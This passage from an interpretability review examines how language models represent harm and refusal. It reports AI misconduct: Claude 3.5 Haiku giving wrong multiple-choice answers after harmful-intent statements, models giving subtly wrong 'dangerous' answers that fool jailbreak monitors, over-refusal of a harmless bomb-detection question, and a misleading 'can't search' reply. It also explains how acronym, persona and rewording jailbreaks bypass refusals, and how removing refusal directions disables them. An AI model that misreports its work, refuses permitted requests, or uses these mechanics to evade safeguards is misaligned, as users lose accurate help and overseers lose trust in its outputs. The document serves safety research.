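The activations group by harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and, a few tokens later, by whether the model will refuse. Zhao and colleagues tried several neighbouring positions, and the last token of the instruction was the only one where the activations grouped by harmfulness in all the models, both for harmful instructions the model accepted and for harmless ones it refused.

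Zhao and colleagues tested an objection to their own reading, that the activations at the end of the prompt might still track harm if the model had misjudged these requests by then. They computed a harm direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

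Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question about whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The model then had to report harm with a word that usually signals agreement.

| Request | Change | Answer |
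|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | "No" |
| Harmless | Add the harm direction | "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Add the refusal direction | "No" |
| Harmful | None | "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Subtract the harm direction | "No" |
| Harmful | Add the refusal direction | "No" |

The results for harmless requests are less conclusive than they look, because "No" is the correct answer but can also begin a refusal. The refusal direction could therefore have produced it regardless of how the model judged the request. The results for harmful requests are stronger evidence. If the refusal direction made a request seem more harmful to the model, it should have kept answering "Certainly", but Zhao and colleagues found that it switched to "No".

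This is evidence against both a single shared signal and Anthropic's suggestion, at least for the direction that Zhao and colleagues measured. It also raises the possibility that the refusal direction is something shallower than a decision to decline, such as a tendency to produce words like "No" and "Sorry".

Two further findings fit the idea of separate signals. Harm directions varied more across categories of harm than refusal directions did. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests left the harm signal largely unchanged. Someone testing only the replies of such a model would see that it no longer refused, but couldn't tell that it still represented harm.

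### How depth and the reply change the picture

*HARC* computed the same two directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, then added a second pair from the first 32 tokens of the reply. It computed the reply's refusal direction by comparing refusals with harmful answers to the same prompts. Keeping the prompts the same removes much of the mixing that affects the original method.

In the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, harm and refusal were separate for the reply as well. At layer 12, all four directions, two for harm and two for refusal, lay close to a single axis. By layer 27, the harm directions were almost at right angles to the refusal directions, though the two harm directions still resembled each other, as did the two refusal directions. The same structure appeared in five model families. So whether a model seems to have one signal or two can depend on which layer a researcher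 picks.

The harm and refusal signals at layer 27 also diverged in successful jailbreaks. When a jailbreak gave the model a persona to play, the harm signal in the prompt stayed active but the refusal signal was weak. Jailbreaks that reworded the request produced the opposite pattern, and the model complied even though the refusal signal was active. This second result is evidence against treating the refusal signal at that layer as the decision itself, because a monitor that relied on it would have predicted a refusal.

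Both signals were strong again once the model was writing its harmful reply. The study measured each kind of reply at the token where its signals peaked, which makes strong signals easier to find. Still, the result suggests that checks for whether a model recognises harm should continue into its reply.

### Features upstream of refusal

If harm and refusal are separate, something has to carry information from one to the other. Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, looked for early SAE features that affect the refusal direction in Gemma-2-2B. They scored each feature at layer 5 as

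score of feature i = (g_1 · d_i) + (g_2 · d_i) + … over all tokens in the prompt

where d_i is the feature's direction and g_t records how a small change at token t would alter the refusal signal at layer 15. The score leaves out the feature's current value, so it can find inactive features that would push towards refusal if they came on.

The researchers wrote three harmless prompts that they expected the model to come close to refusing. The model answered all three. One asked how to run a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, and the top features for this prompt included ones for death, infectious disease and apocalyptic themes. When the researchers added the "infectious disease" feature to the prompt's tokens at its highest recorded value, the model refused and mentioned a "potentially dangerous pathogen".

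Another prompt was a question about how to get a client to pay for a service. With a "scam" feature added, the model refused to explain how to scam people, although that was not the question. With the refusal direction added instead, it declined to help but called asking for payment "a legitimate business practice". A refusal without a judgement of harm might look like this, though this is only one reply.

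For the third prompt, which was about hugging someone, the features with the most negative scores included those for greetings, farewells and social gestures, so a harmless reading of a request may suppress refusal.

A reader who commented on the study warned against relying on the wording of refusals, since a model may decide to refuse before it produces a justification. The stronger evidence is that adding the top features changed the refusal signal much more than adding random ones did. But the study used handmade prompts and an arbitrarily chosen layer, layer 5.

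Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the link from harm to refusal more systematically, in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they found the SAE features that most influenced refusal. They labelled the features common to all seven categories as refusal features (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) and the rest, which were specific to some categories, as harm features.

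If the harm features drive refusal, suppressing them should weaken the refusal features later in the prompt. To test this, the researchers set the harm features to −3 times their usual values and compared the effect with that of a random set containing 100 times as many features.

| Model | Features suppressed | Fall in refusal features | Fall in probability of opening with "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
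| Gemma-2-2B | Harm | 48% | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Random | 5% | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harm | 51% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 19% | 0.04 |

This is good evidence that the harm features influence the refusal features, but weaker evidence that the harm features are labelled correctly. Yeo and colleagues called a feature a harm feature because it was specific to certain categories, and a feature that responds to the typical wording of requests about drugs could qualify too. They also chose all their candidates from features that point roughly along the refusal direction, so they would have missed harm features that point elsewhere.

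Their most effective refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B came from layer 11, next to the layer where *HARC* found harm and refusal most tightly coupled. Anthropic's suggestion could therefore be partly right about directions from a model's middle layers, even if it is wrong about those from later layers.

### One direction or many?

Researchers also disagree about whether refusal itself has a single direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) defines a refusal direction by its effects. Adding more of it should make refusals steadily more likely, and removing it should stop the model refusing harmful requests without changing its behaviour on harmless ones.

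They then trained directions to meet these conditions, whereas Arditi and colleagues had computed one from averages. The trained directions had fewer side effects. Gemma 2 9B normally scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Removing the averaged direction lowered the score to 52.8, while removing the trained one lowered it to 56.7. The averaged direction seems to contain some information that refusal doesn't need.

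The search also found whole regions of directions that control refusal. Such a region is a cone, made up of every combination

r = λ_1 b_1 + λ_2 b_2 + … + λ_N b_N

where the b's are directions at right angles to one another and no λ is negative. The cones had up to five dimensions. This doesn't refute the earlier experiments, which Arditi and colleagues described as proof that a controlling direction exists. It does refute the idea that each model has only one.

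Directions at right angles can still affect each other. If an MLP layer reads direction A and writes along direction B, removing A weakens B, whatever the angle between them. The harm and refusal directions could be related in this way, so a low cosine similarity between them doesn't mean that refusal is independent of harm. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, in which removing one direction must leave the signal along the other unchanged across the layers. They still found several refusal directions that passed.

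The directions in a cone don't seem to be backups for one another, because removing any one of them stops refusals. One possible explanation is that the model refuses only when their signals add up to a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 3 and two signals supply 2 each, removing either one prevents the refusal.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) asked whether different kinds of refusal share a direction. Their 11 categories included safety categories such as hate speech and crime, as well as requests with missing information, requests beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for these categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for the safety categories were more similar to one another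 than to the rest.

Adding any of these directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused. The model refused more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, which could be an appeal to policy, a request for missing context or a softer deflection.

Removing the safety direction sharply reduced refusals in most of the safety categories, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of the prompts in the other categories. Joad and colleagues designed their controlled test to have the unmodified model refuse half of the prompts that called for a refusal, so refusals in the other categories may have fallen only slightly.

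Removing a direction for refusal in general should have stopped all the refusals, while removing a direction for harm should have left those unrelated to harm in place. The result is closer to the second prediction, which gives Anthropic's suggestion some support. But it would also fit a direction specific to safety refusals, and the reply test of Zhao and colleagues favours that explanation. A researcher could combine the two experiments to help separate these explanations, by removing the safety direction and then asking the model whether each request is harmful.

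Joad and colleagues also found some SAE features shared across the categories and others specific to one kind of refusal. They read all of these features at the token just before the reply, and note that separating features driven by the request from those driven by the coming reply would require reading earlier positions.

### Features that come on when others are removed

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) looked for sets of SAE features whose removal turns a refusal into compliance, again in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They succeeded on 33% of 861 harmful prompts in Gemma and 70% in Llama. Removing the same number of random active features worked on five prompts in Gemma and none in Llama.

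Many of the features in these sets were inactive on the prompts for which the search had selected them. Removing these inactive features still had an effect, even though setting a feature to zero should change nothing if it is already at zero. When the researchers removed only the active features, the number of prompts on which removal worked fell from about 280 to 103 in Gemma, and from about 600 to 372 in Llama. They conclude that some inactive features act as backups and become active once others are removed.

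In Llama, about three quarters of the redundant features activated at special tokens, almost always the one that marks the start of the text. Yeo and colleagues had excluded this token from their own analysis because its activations are abnormally large and, in their view, uninformative. Some of the new activity could therefore be a side effect of disturbing the model.

The evidence is stronger in Gemma than in Llama. When Prakash and colleagues turned these features up in Gemma during a question about the benefits of meditation, the model described meditation as potentially harmful at lower settings and refused to answer at higher ones. In Llama, the same test produced only garbled text with a few stray "no"s.

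The features are also hard to label. The researchers labelled Llama's refusal-related features by the kinds of harmful prompt that activated them, then asked three people to label the same features using each one's description and the examples that activated it most. The people's labels matched the researchers' only 13.42% of the time.

Redundant features are compatible with a single controlling direction, because the signal along that direction is a sum over features:

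refusal signal = f_1 (d_1 · r̂) + f_2 (d_2 · r̂) + … + the parts from the SAE's offset and reconstruction error

where r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. Removing the direction at every layer sets this total to zero, whichever features supply it, including any that come on late. Removing features one at a time leaves the model free to make up the total from others, including some that a list of the features active on the prompt would leave out.

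## What do the tools show when handling goes wrong?

When a model helps with a harmful request, it may have missed the harm, or recognised it and helped anyway, and the reply often doesn't show which. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that these two failures need different safeguards.

Three Anthropic studies looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku for the causes of three failures: a jailbreak that partly worked, a refusal of a harmless question, and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions after the user mentioned a harmful purpose. The studies of the refusal and the wrong answers appeared in informal updates, which Anthropic asks readers to treat like early results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

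### A word hidden in an acronym

Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses when someone asks it directly how to make a bomb. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt that made the same request but hid the word "bomb" in an acronym. The model wrote out the word, gave one sentence of information about making a bomb, then stopped and declined to give details.

The researchers wanted to know why the model didn't refuse at the start, why it still didn't refuse after writing the word, and why it stopped when it did. They built attribution graphs for several points in the reply and compared the active features with those active on the direct request.

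In the graph for the start of the reply, features for taking initial letters combined with each word of the phrase separately, and each combination pushed towards one letter of the output. No feature brought the letters together as "bomb", so the graph doesn't support the explanation that the model decoded the acronym, recognised the word and answered anyway.

A model can spell a word this way without representing it. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model chooses a whole four-letter word at once, and that each of four paths adds 2 to the score of every word with the right letter in one position. "Bomb" scores 8, "tomb" 6 and "book" 4, so the model picks "bomb", although each path carries only one letter. In the real process, one group of features for the letter B didn't help to produce the word as expected, and the model had about a 10% chance of getting the ending wrong.

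So at the point where the model would normally have begun to refuse, its harm features had no representation of the dangerous word to respond to. Two features that seem related to harmful requests or refusals were active just before the reply, but only at about 2% of their values on the direct request. A less specific feature that often accompanies refusals reached 30% of its value.

### Why the model didn't refuse once it had written the word

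After the first word of the reply, "bomb" was in the text, so the model no longer had to decode anything. Lindsey and colleagues found two features on that word that might be related to harm or refusal, active at about 30% and 10% of their highest values on the direct request. The graphs traced the next few words mostly to copying and grammar, and showed no strong path towards a refusal.

Attribution graphs contain only active features, so they couldn't show why the refusal features had stayed inactive. The researchers formed a hypothesis by comparing the jailbreak with a direct request. The direct request activated features for making a bomb, which in turn activated the harmful-request features. In the jailbreak, features for a how-to request and for bombs were both active, but the model's attention heads had apparently failed to combine them. The "making a bomb" features became active only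 when the model restated the request in its own words.

To test this, the researchers added features at the word "bomb" in the reply:

| Feature added | Result |
|---|---|
| A "making a bomb" feature, at 10 times its value later in the reply | Harmful-request features activate, and the model can refuse immediately |
| General features for the word "bomb", at a range of strengths | The probability of refusing rises from almost nothing to 6% at most |

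Strengthening the model's representation of bombs did little, while adding the combined idea of making bombs could produce a refusal, which supports the hypothesis. However, the test used ten times the later value, so it shows that the feature can trigger a refusal, but not that it would have done so at an ordinary value.

### Why it stopped when it did

By the time the model had restated the request, two "making a bomb" features had reached roughly 80% of their values on the direct request. The model now represented what the user was asking for, but had only about a 5% chance of starting a refusal at that point. One word later, it still turned to a refusal in about 30% of its possible continuations. Once it began giving actual information, it almost always finished the sentence or clause.

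The model refused at the start of the next sentence, with the word "However". In the graph for that word, the harmful-request features combined with features that respond to the beginning of a new sentence. Lindsey and colleagues describe two competing tendencies, one towards refusing and one towards finishing what the model had begun to write. The tendency to produce a grammatical, consistent sentence delayed the refusal until the sentence ended.

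Switching off the new-sentence features confirmed that they matter, but they seem to help the model refuse mainly by changing what it attends to, rather than in the way the graph showed. A graph with frozen attention can't show this effect. When the researchers switched the features off and kept the attention patterns frozen, the model mostly stopped writing "However" and refused directly, beginning with "I". Some of its refusal features had already been making "I" more likely and "However" less likely. When the researchers switched the new-sentence features off and let attention change in response, the model went on complying.

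This explanation applies to one prompt, and replacing one word in the phrase behind the acronym made the model likely to refuse as soon as it had restated the request. In the persona jailbreaks that *HARC* examined, by contrast, the harm signal was strong from the start and only the refusal signal was weak. Limited evidence suggests that there may not always be a single missing feature to restore. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) had only four successful jailbreaks to work with, and ablating the top three features restored a refusal in none of them.

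### A refusal that didn't depend on the verb

The researchers had also tried a prompt that spelled out "bomb" with spaces between the letters, which the model refused. They planned to use this failed jailbreak as a comparison and expected it to fall between the direct request and the acronym, with the model still refusing but closer to complying than it was with the direct request.

The attribution graph in Anthropic's April 2025 update surprised the researchers. The model did join the letters into a word, and features for bombs led through harmful-request features to the refusal. But the researchers found no features for making a bomb, and the verb "make" only weakly influenced one early harmful-request feature. This seemed to contradict the acronym study, where general features for "bomb" couldn't make refusal the most likely outcome.

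If the verb has almost no influence, changing it should make no difference. The researchers replaced "make" with "detect", which turns a request for a weapon into a question about safety, and the model refused again. Its reply said that it doesn't give advice about creating explosives, although the user hadn't asked for any. Across the two studies, the model responded as follows:

| How the prompt gave the word | Request about making a bomb | Question about detecting one |
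|---|---|---|
| Written normally | Refused | Answered |
| Hidden in an acronym | Partly answered, then refused | Answered |
| Spelled out with spaces | Refused | Refused |

The model refused the harmless question only when the word was spelled out. Further tests of the model's replies alone, not its internals, confirmed that this spelling, which was meant as a jailbreak, made the model more likely to refuse than an ordinary question did.

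The tests on the replies were important because the graph alone was weak evidence about the verb. Tracing back from the early harmful-request features led mostly to error nodes, and the verb could have acted through those nodes without leaving a visible path. Changing the verb in the prompt ruled out a large effect by any route.

### A refusal that misstated the question

The user had asked about detecting explosives, but the model mentioned creating them. To find out why, the researchers built another graph for the word "creating". The word traced back to features for bombs and features for naming something the model would refuse to do. Once the response had begun with "I do not provide", the sentence had to end with something the model refuses, and making bombs was a plausible choice.

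They tested this by setting groups of features to −10 times their usual values:

| Group suppressed | Features for saying "making" | What the model then declined to help with |
|---|---|---|
| Saying "bomb" | Fell to 1% of their original value | Identifying particular people or groups |
| The assistant refusing | Fell to zero | Detecting bombs |

Without the bomb features, the model named a different activity that it normally refuses. Without the refusal features, it named what the user had asked about, even though it would normally help with that. Both results fit the explanation from the graph for "creating", which suggests that the model was only filling in something it would plausibly refuse. The wording of this refusal is therefore a poor guide to its cause, because it reads as if the model had mistaken the question for a request to build a bomb.

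The researchers still don't know why the model refused. The bomb features can't explain it by themselves, because the main candidate among them was also active on the ordinary question about detection. The model may have refused because the spaced letters look like jailbreaks it learned to refuse in training. If so, there might be a feature for obscured text that feeds the harmful-request features. The researchers found no direct evidence of one, though it could be hidden in the error nodes.

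### Wrong answers after a mention of harm

A model can also handle a request badly without refusing or complying. In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 multiple-choice questions, each with two options. When the researchers began each prompt with a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1% (62 of 129). On the rest, the model chose the wrong option rather than declining to answer.

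Random guessing would get about half of the questions right, so the score doesn't show whether the model withheld answers or lost track of them. The researchers considered three explanations:

1. The model treats the wrong answer as true when the context is harmful.
2. It picks out the right answer, but a later layer swaps it for the wrong one.
3. Refusal features stop it from picking out the right answer in the first place.

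Ordinary attribution graphs are little help here because they treat attention patterns as fixed, and a model answers a multiple-choice question largely by attending to one option rather than another.

### How features direct attention

An attention head scores each token it can draw information from, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The token receiving the information has a query, and each token it could receive information from has a key. The score depends on how well the query and key match.

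Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found a way to explain these scores in terms of features. They write the residual stream at both tokens as a weighted sum of SAE features and multiply out the result, which gives

score = Σ q_i × k_j × (d_i · W d_j) + terms for the offsets and reconstruction errors

Here q_i is the value of feature i at the query token, k_j is the value of feature j at the key token, and W is the head's table of weights. The sum runs over every pair of features. A pair with a positive product increases attention to the key token, and a pair with a negative product reduces it.

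Kamath and colleagues used this to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers an ordinary history question with three options. A "correct answer" feature is active at the right option, and features at the end of the prompt represent the need for a multiple-choice answer. These features interact positively in a small group of attention heads, so the heads attend to the right option and carry its letter forward. The researchers could change the model's choice by suppressing the "correct answer" feature on the right option and adding it to a wrong one.

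The method explains an attention score more directly than it explains the final attention pattern, which depends on the scores of all the tokens. Researchers still have to search by hand for the interactions that push attention away from a token. The method also didn't reveal how the model identifies the correct answer, because error nodes obscured part of that computation.

### How the model loses the right answer

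In the harm-pressure study, the "correct answer" feature was weaker after a statement of harmful intent, but it was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases. This counts against the first explanation, that the model treats the wrong answer as true. The answer-selecting heads frequently attended more to the wrong option, whereas the second explanation requires them to keep favouring the right one. The problem therefore arises in attention.

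One refusal feature seemed to interfere with these heads. The researchers call it "refuse and redirect" because, in ordinary text, it is active when an assistant detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Suppressing this feature alone raised accuracy from 48.1% to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect, which makes it less likely that the feature works by changing the model's behaviour generally.

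The researchers expected the refusal feature to act against the "correct answer" feature, but that interaction was negligible. The refusal feature instead interacted with harm-detection features, which are active on harmful phrases. For comparison, the researchers measured the interactions between 1,000 random pairs of features in an answer-selecting head. The interaction between the refusal and harm features was negative, 3.4 standard deviations below the average of the random pairs.

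A small example shows how this could make a head choose the wrong option. Suppose the "correct answer" feature adds 2 to the right option's score. The refusal feature is 1.5 at the query, and the harm feature is 2 on the right option and 0.5 on the wrong one. If each option's score falls by the product of its refusal and harm values, the right option loses 3 and the wrong one loses 0.75. The last column assumes the head attends only to these two options.

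| Condition | Score of right option | Score of wrong option | Attention to right option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of harm | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Mention of harm | −1 | −0.75 | 44% |
| Refusal feature switched off | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Harm feature raised to 2 on the wrong option | −1 | −3 | 88% |
| Harm feature removed from the right option | 2 | −0.75 | 94% |

This works only if the harm feature is stronger on the right option than on the wrong one. If it lowered both scores by the same amount, the right option would still score higher.

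### The asymmetry

In the example, changing the harm feature on either option restores the right answer. In the real model, strengthening the feature on the wrong option, which presumably made that option register as more harmful, raised accuracy to 81%. But weakening the feature on the right option didn't consistently help.

The researchers suggest that the model may spread its detection of harm over many features and layers. If so, turning one feature down would leave the others in place, while turning one up could still make the wrong option stand out. This fits with their having to steer the harm feature at more layers, and earlier ones, than the refusal feature. The reconstruction error also interacts with the refusal feature in ways they haven't worked out, so part of the harm signal may lie outside the features.

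There is strong evidence that the refusal feature can cause wrong answers, though a comparison with random features suppressed by the same amount would make it stronger. The evidence that it does so through this particular harm feature is weaker, because removing that feature from the right option should have helped but did not.

### Is the model being deceptive?

One reason to study these wrong answers was to find out whether the model worked out the right answer and then deliberately gave the other one. The mechanism the researchers found doesn't require such a plan. Refusal and harm features lower the score of the right option, so the wrong option sometimes scores higher. A model that knew all the answers and set out to mislead the user would also have scored far below 48.1%. The model may still have been strategic on some questions, but interference from these features seems a better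 explanation for the overall result.

The same mechanism may be useful elsewhere. When a user lists medical symptoms and asks for a diagnosis, Claude 3.5 Haiku typically declines and recommends a doctor. The refusal feature also interacts negatively with a feature that represents lists of symptoms, and the model tends not to attend to the symptoms. The researchers saw a similar pattern when a user asked for a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a legitimate one. In an open conversation, turning away from the harmful part of a request can lead to a sensible alternative, but in a two-choice question the only alternative is the wrong answer.

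The base model answered all 129 questions correctly even with the harmful statements, so later training must have introduced the behaviour. The researchers don't know which training examples were responsible, or whether training created the mechanism or extended an existing one. Probably nobody deliberately trained the model to give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, so this looks more like an unplanned side effect of teaching it to refuse and redirect.

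### How well the explanation holds up

"Correct answer" features may not fully explain how models answer multiple-choice questions. *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* tested Llama 3 models on prompts that listed the options before the question. A model can't mark an option as correct before reading the question, because attention only covers earlier text. Yet Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered 91.8% of a set of easy science questions correctly in this format, compared with 98.6% when the question came first. The attention heads that contributed most to the answer were the same in both formats.

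Those models must have some other way of finding the answer, which they may also use when the question comes first. But the study looked only at heads that affect the output directly, and the same heads could use different information in the two formats. It also tested Llama models, and Claude may work differently. The objection still partly applies to the harm-pressure study, because that study relied on the "correct answer" feature to show that the model hadn't started treating the wrong answer as true. If Claude also represents the answer in other ways, that feature gives only a partial view. The 93% accuracy after suppressing the refusal feature doesn't depend on whether that view is complete.

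Harm pressure also occurs outside the older Claude model, and *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) includes a 146-item test of it in the open model Qwen3.6-27B. But the answer keys in datasets of this kind can contain mistakes, which can make a correct answer look like a lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had another model check a similar dataset of replies from Llama 3.3 70B. That model's answers differed from the answer key on 34% of the replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest.

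Anthropic's set is less vulnerable to this problem because Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed with the answer key on every question before the harmful statements appeared. Even so, a wrong answer is a lie only if the model believes something else, as Cooney and colleagues stress, and the accuracy figures alone can't show that it does.

### Which claims failed

The three failures affect different parts of what it means to handle harmful inputs as intended:

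| Failure | What went wrong | What output tests could find |
|---|---|---|
| Acronym jailbreak | Rewording the request defeated the refusal. The model first failed to represent the harm, then represented it but kept answering | The partial compliance, but not its cause |
| Spelled-out word | A harmless question set off a refusal, probably because of a surface cue | The over-refusal, if someone tried the harmless question |
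| Harm pressure | The model represented the harm, but this led to a wrong answer instead of a refusal or a safe reply | The errors, if the tester knew the right answers |

The reply to the acronym prompt shows that the model partly complied, but not that it missed the harm at first and then recognised it too late to stop the sentence. This jailbreak, like those in *HARC*, is a reason to keep monitoring during the reply, when the "making a bomb" features approached their usual strength.

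With the spelled-out word, the graph gave the researchers a reason to try a harmless question in the same disguise. They might not have thought of this test otherwise, because people who test jailbreaks usually count a refusal as a success and move on. But a tester who routinely tried every disguise with both harmful and harmless requests would have found the over-refusal without a graph, and probably faster. Neither method has found the cause. The verb's weak influence is good evidence that the refusal didn't depend on what made the original request harmful, but the role of the spacing is still a guess.

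The wrong answers count as a failure even though they deny help to a user who has announced a harmful purpose. As Lynch and colleagues note, Anthropic asks Claude in its constitution not to secretly withhold effort on a task, so a wrong answer isn't a safe reply in the sense the company intends. It would also give false information, without warning, to a person whose purpose the model has misjudged.

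Researchers first see harm pressure by comparing a model's answers with and without the harmful statement, which requires no access to its internals. Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* found a related behaviour in the same way. When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to search for code repositories about delicious fish, it listed some, but when the subject was rotten fish, it replied that it couldn't search. The second reply was not exactly false, since the model had no internet access, but comparing the two shows that the model interpreted "search" more narrowly when the subject was unpleasant. The examples were cherry-picked, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

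Comparing outputs becomes much harder when the question is open-ended and the tester doesn't know the answer. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* found that some models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but are subtly wrong, making them harmless in practice. Every output-based jailbreak monitor in the study mistook these answers for successful jailbreaks. Linear probes on the models' activations reliably detected the deception.

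## Does changing a feature show that the model normally uses it?

In several tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers pushed features far beyond the values they take without intervention. A push that strong may set off computations that the model doesn't ordinarily perform.

Anyone checking why a model refuses requests needs to know which features affect its refusals in normal use. If a harm feature affects refusals only when a researcher turns it up, its value does little to explain why the model refuses a real user.

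### Four claims about a feature

In *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), Tong Che and Yilong Li separate four claims that are easy to run together. Applied to a feature that supposedly causes refusals of harmful requests, they would be:

| Claim | What it means | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The feature has different values on harmful and harmless requests | The difference also appears on requests that nobody used to find the feature |
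| Control | Changing the feature changes how often the model refuses | The predicted effect at a measured value, compared with the natural range |
| Sufficiency | The feature's natural value on a harmful request can bring about a refusal | Copying that value into a matched harmless request |
| Use | The model's refusal depends on the feature's natural value | Copying in the harmless value, or restoring the feature after an earlier edit |

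A feature's natural range is the set of values it takes on ordinary inputs, without intervention. Che and Li test sufficiency and use only with values observed on such inputs. They also treat both as matters of degree, so a feature can account for a fifth of the difference in refusals or nearly all of it.

### Installation, removal and rescue

Take a set of matched pairs. Let R(prompt, value) be the refusal rate on one kind of prompt when the feature has a given value. The feature's natural value is z₁ on the harmful prompt and z₀ on the harmless one. Then

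natural contrast = R(harmful, z₁) − R(harmless, z₀)

installation = [R(harmless, z₁) − R(harmless, z₀)] / natural contrast

removal = [R(harmful, z₁) − R(harmful, z₀)] / natural contrast

Downstream rescue starts with an edit earlier in the model that changes both the feature and the refusal rate. The researcher leaves that edit in place, restores the feature to z₁, and measures how much of the lost behaviour returns:

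rescue = (refusals regained by restoring the feature) / (refusals lost to the earlier edit)

Here is an invented example with 100 pairs:

| Run | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, no change | 90 |
| Harmless prompts, no change | 10 |
| Harmless prompts with the feature's harmful values | 26 |
| Harmful prompts with the feature's harmless values | 50 |
| Harmful prompts after an earlier edit | 30 |
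| Harmful prompts after that edit, with the feature restored | 45 |

The natural contrast is 80. The installation score is 16/80 = 0.2, the removal score is 40/80 = 0.5 and the rescue score is 15/60 = 0.25. Che and Li call the installation score the sufficiency strength and the larger of the other two the use strength, here 0.5. They use the larger score because removing a feature can have little effect if backup components compensate, and restoring it may rescue nothing if it works only together with other features.

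So the model relies on this feature for about half of the difference in refusals, but the feature can cause only a few refusals on its own. A steering experiment might still raise refusals of the harmless prompts from 10 to 95 without changing any of the three scores.

### A feature that steers well and carries little

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* mainly audits two SAE features in Gemma 2 2B that Ferrando and colleagues published in 2025. One tends to be active on names the model knows little about, such as the title of an obscure film. Steering with it makes the model decline to answer questions about the name. Declining for lack of knowledge is different from refusing a harmful request.

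The usual tests gave positive results. In pairs of one known and one unknown name, the feature had a higher value on the unknown name about 75% of the time. Steering with the feature raised the model's abstention rate on 400 questions about unknown names from 33.0% to 79.0%.

Che and Li then took 400 new questions and set the feature's value at only the last token of the name. They used one value near the top of the feature's natural range and another equal to what the published steering produces.

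| Condition | Feature value | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Median 4.8, highest 31.7 | 37.0% |
| Natural value | 15.5 | 38.5% |
| High value | 117.8 | 49.0% |

The natural value made no clear difference. Even the high value, almost four times the largest observed without intervention, added only 12 points, while the published steering added 46. That steering also changed the tokens after the name, which probably explains much of its extra effect.

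Swapping natural values between 148 matched pairs gave an installation score of 0.12, a net change of about five questions, and a removal score of 0.07, a net change of about three. Neither score was clearly different from zero, and 148 pairs is too few for a precise estimate.

The other feature tends to be active on familiar names. It failed a test that used two names for the same thing, such as a video game's full title and its initials. The model answered correctly 11.2 percentage points more often when the question used the common name. Copying the whole residual stream at the name from the common-name question into the rare-name question recovered almost all of this gain (10.6 points). Copying only the feature's value recovered none of it (−0.2 points), so the information was at that location but this feature didn't carry it.

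### A refusal direction as a control

Che and Li ran a positive control in the same model to check whether the features failed only because edits this small never change its behaviour. At one layer and one token, they set the activation along a refusal direction to its average value on prompts the model refuses. Refusals rose by 29 percentage points on 100 held-out prompts, so an edit within the natural range can have a large effect.

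The control concerns refusing on instruction and gives no direct evidence about harm, because the researchers computed the direction from pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they told the model to answer or to refuse. It also worked much better one way than the other. Setting the direction to its average on answered prompts lowered refusals by only 6 points, whereas removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45.

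These results show that a feature can separate two groups of inputs and steer the model strongly, yet do very little at its natural values. They don't show that models leave their harm features unused, but separation and steering are the main evidence for many of the harm and refusal features in earlier sections. For example, O'Brien and colleagues' steering of Phi-3 Mini is evidence of control rather than normal use. Chu and colleagues came closer to testing sufficiency and use by swapping the detection heads' natural outputs, though only for a signal inside the model.

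### Sufficient but barely used, and the reverse

An SAE may have split the idea of an unfamiliar name in an unhelpful way. Che and Li therefore also tested ordinary directions, computed as the average difference in activations between known and unknown names. For comparison, they included 147 features that Pythia-70M, a very small model, uses to match a verb to its subject.

| What they tested | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
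|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not tested |

The verb features do well on every test, so high scores are possible, at least for a simple grammatical rule. Llama's direction can produce nearly the full difference in abstention, but the model hardly depends on it at that token, perhaps because other components compensate when it changes. Removing Gemma's direction affects the behaviour, but the direction can't produce most of it alone.

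As with patching whole heads, a study of refusals needs to test both installing a direction and removing it. A harm direction like Llama's would look like the main cause of refusals if it were only installed, and irrelevant if it were only removed.

### How a patch can open a dormant path

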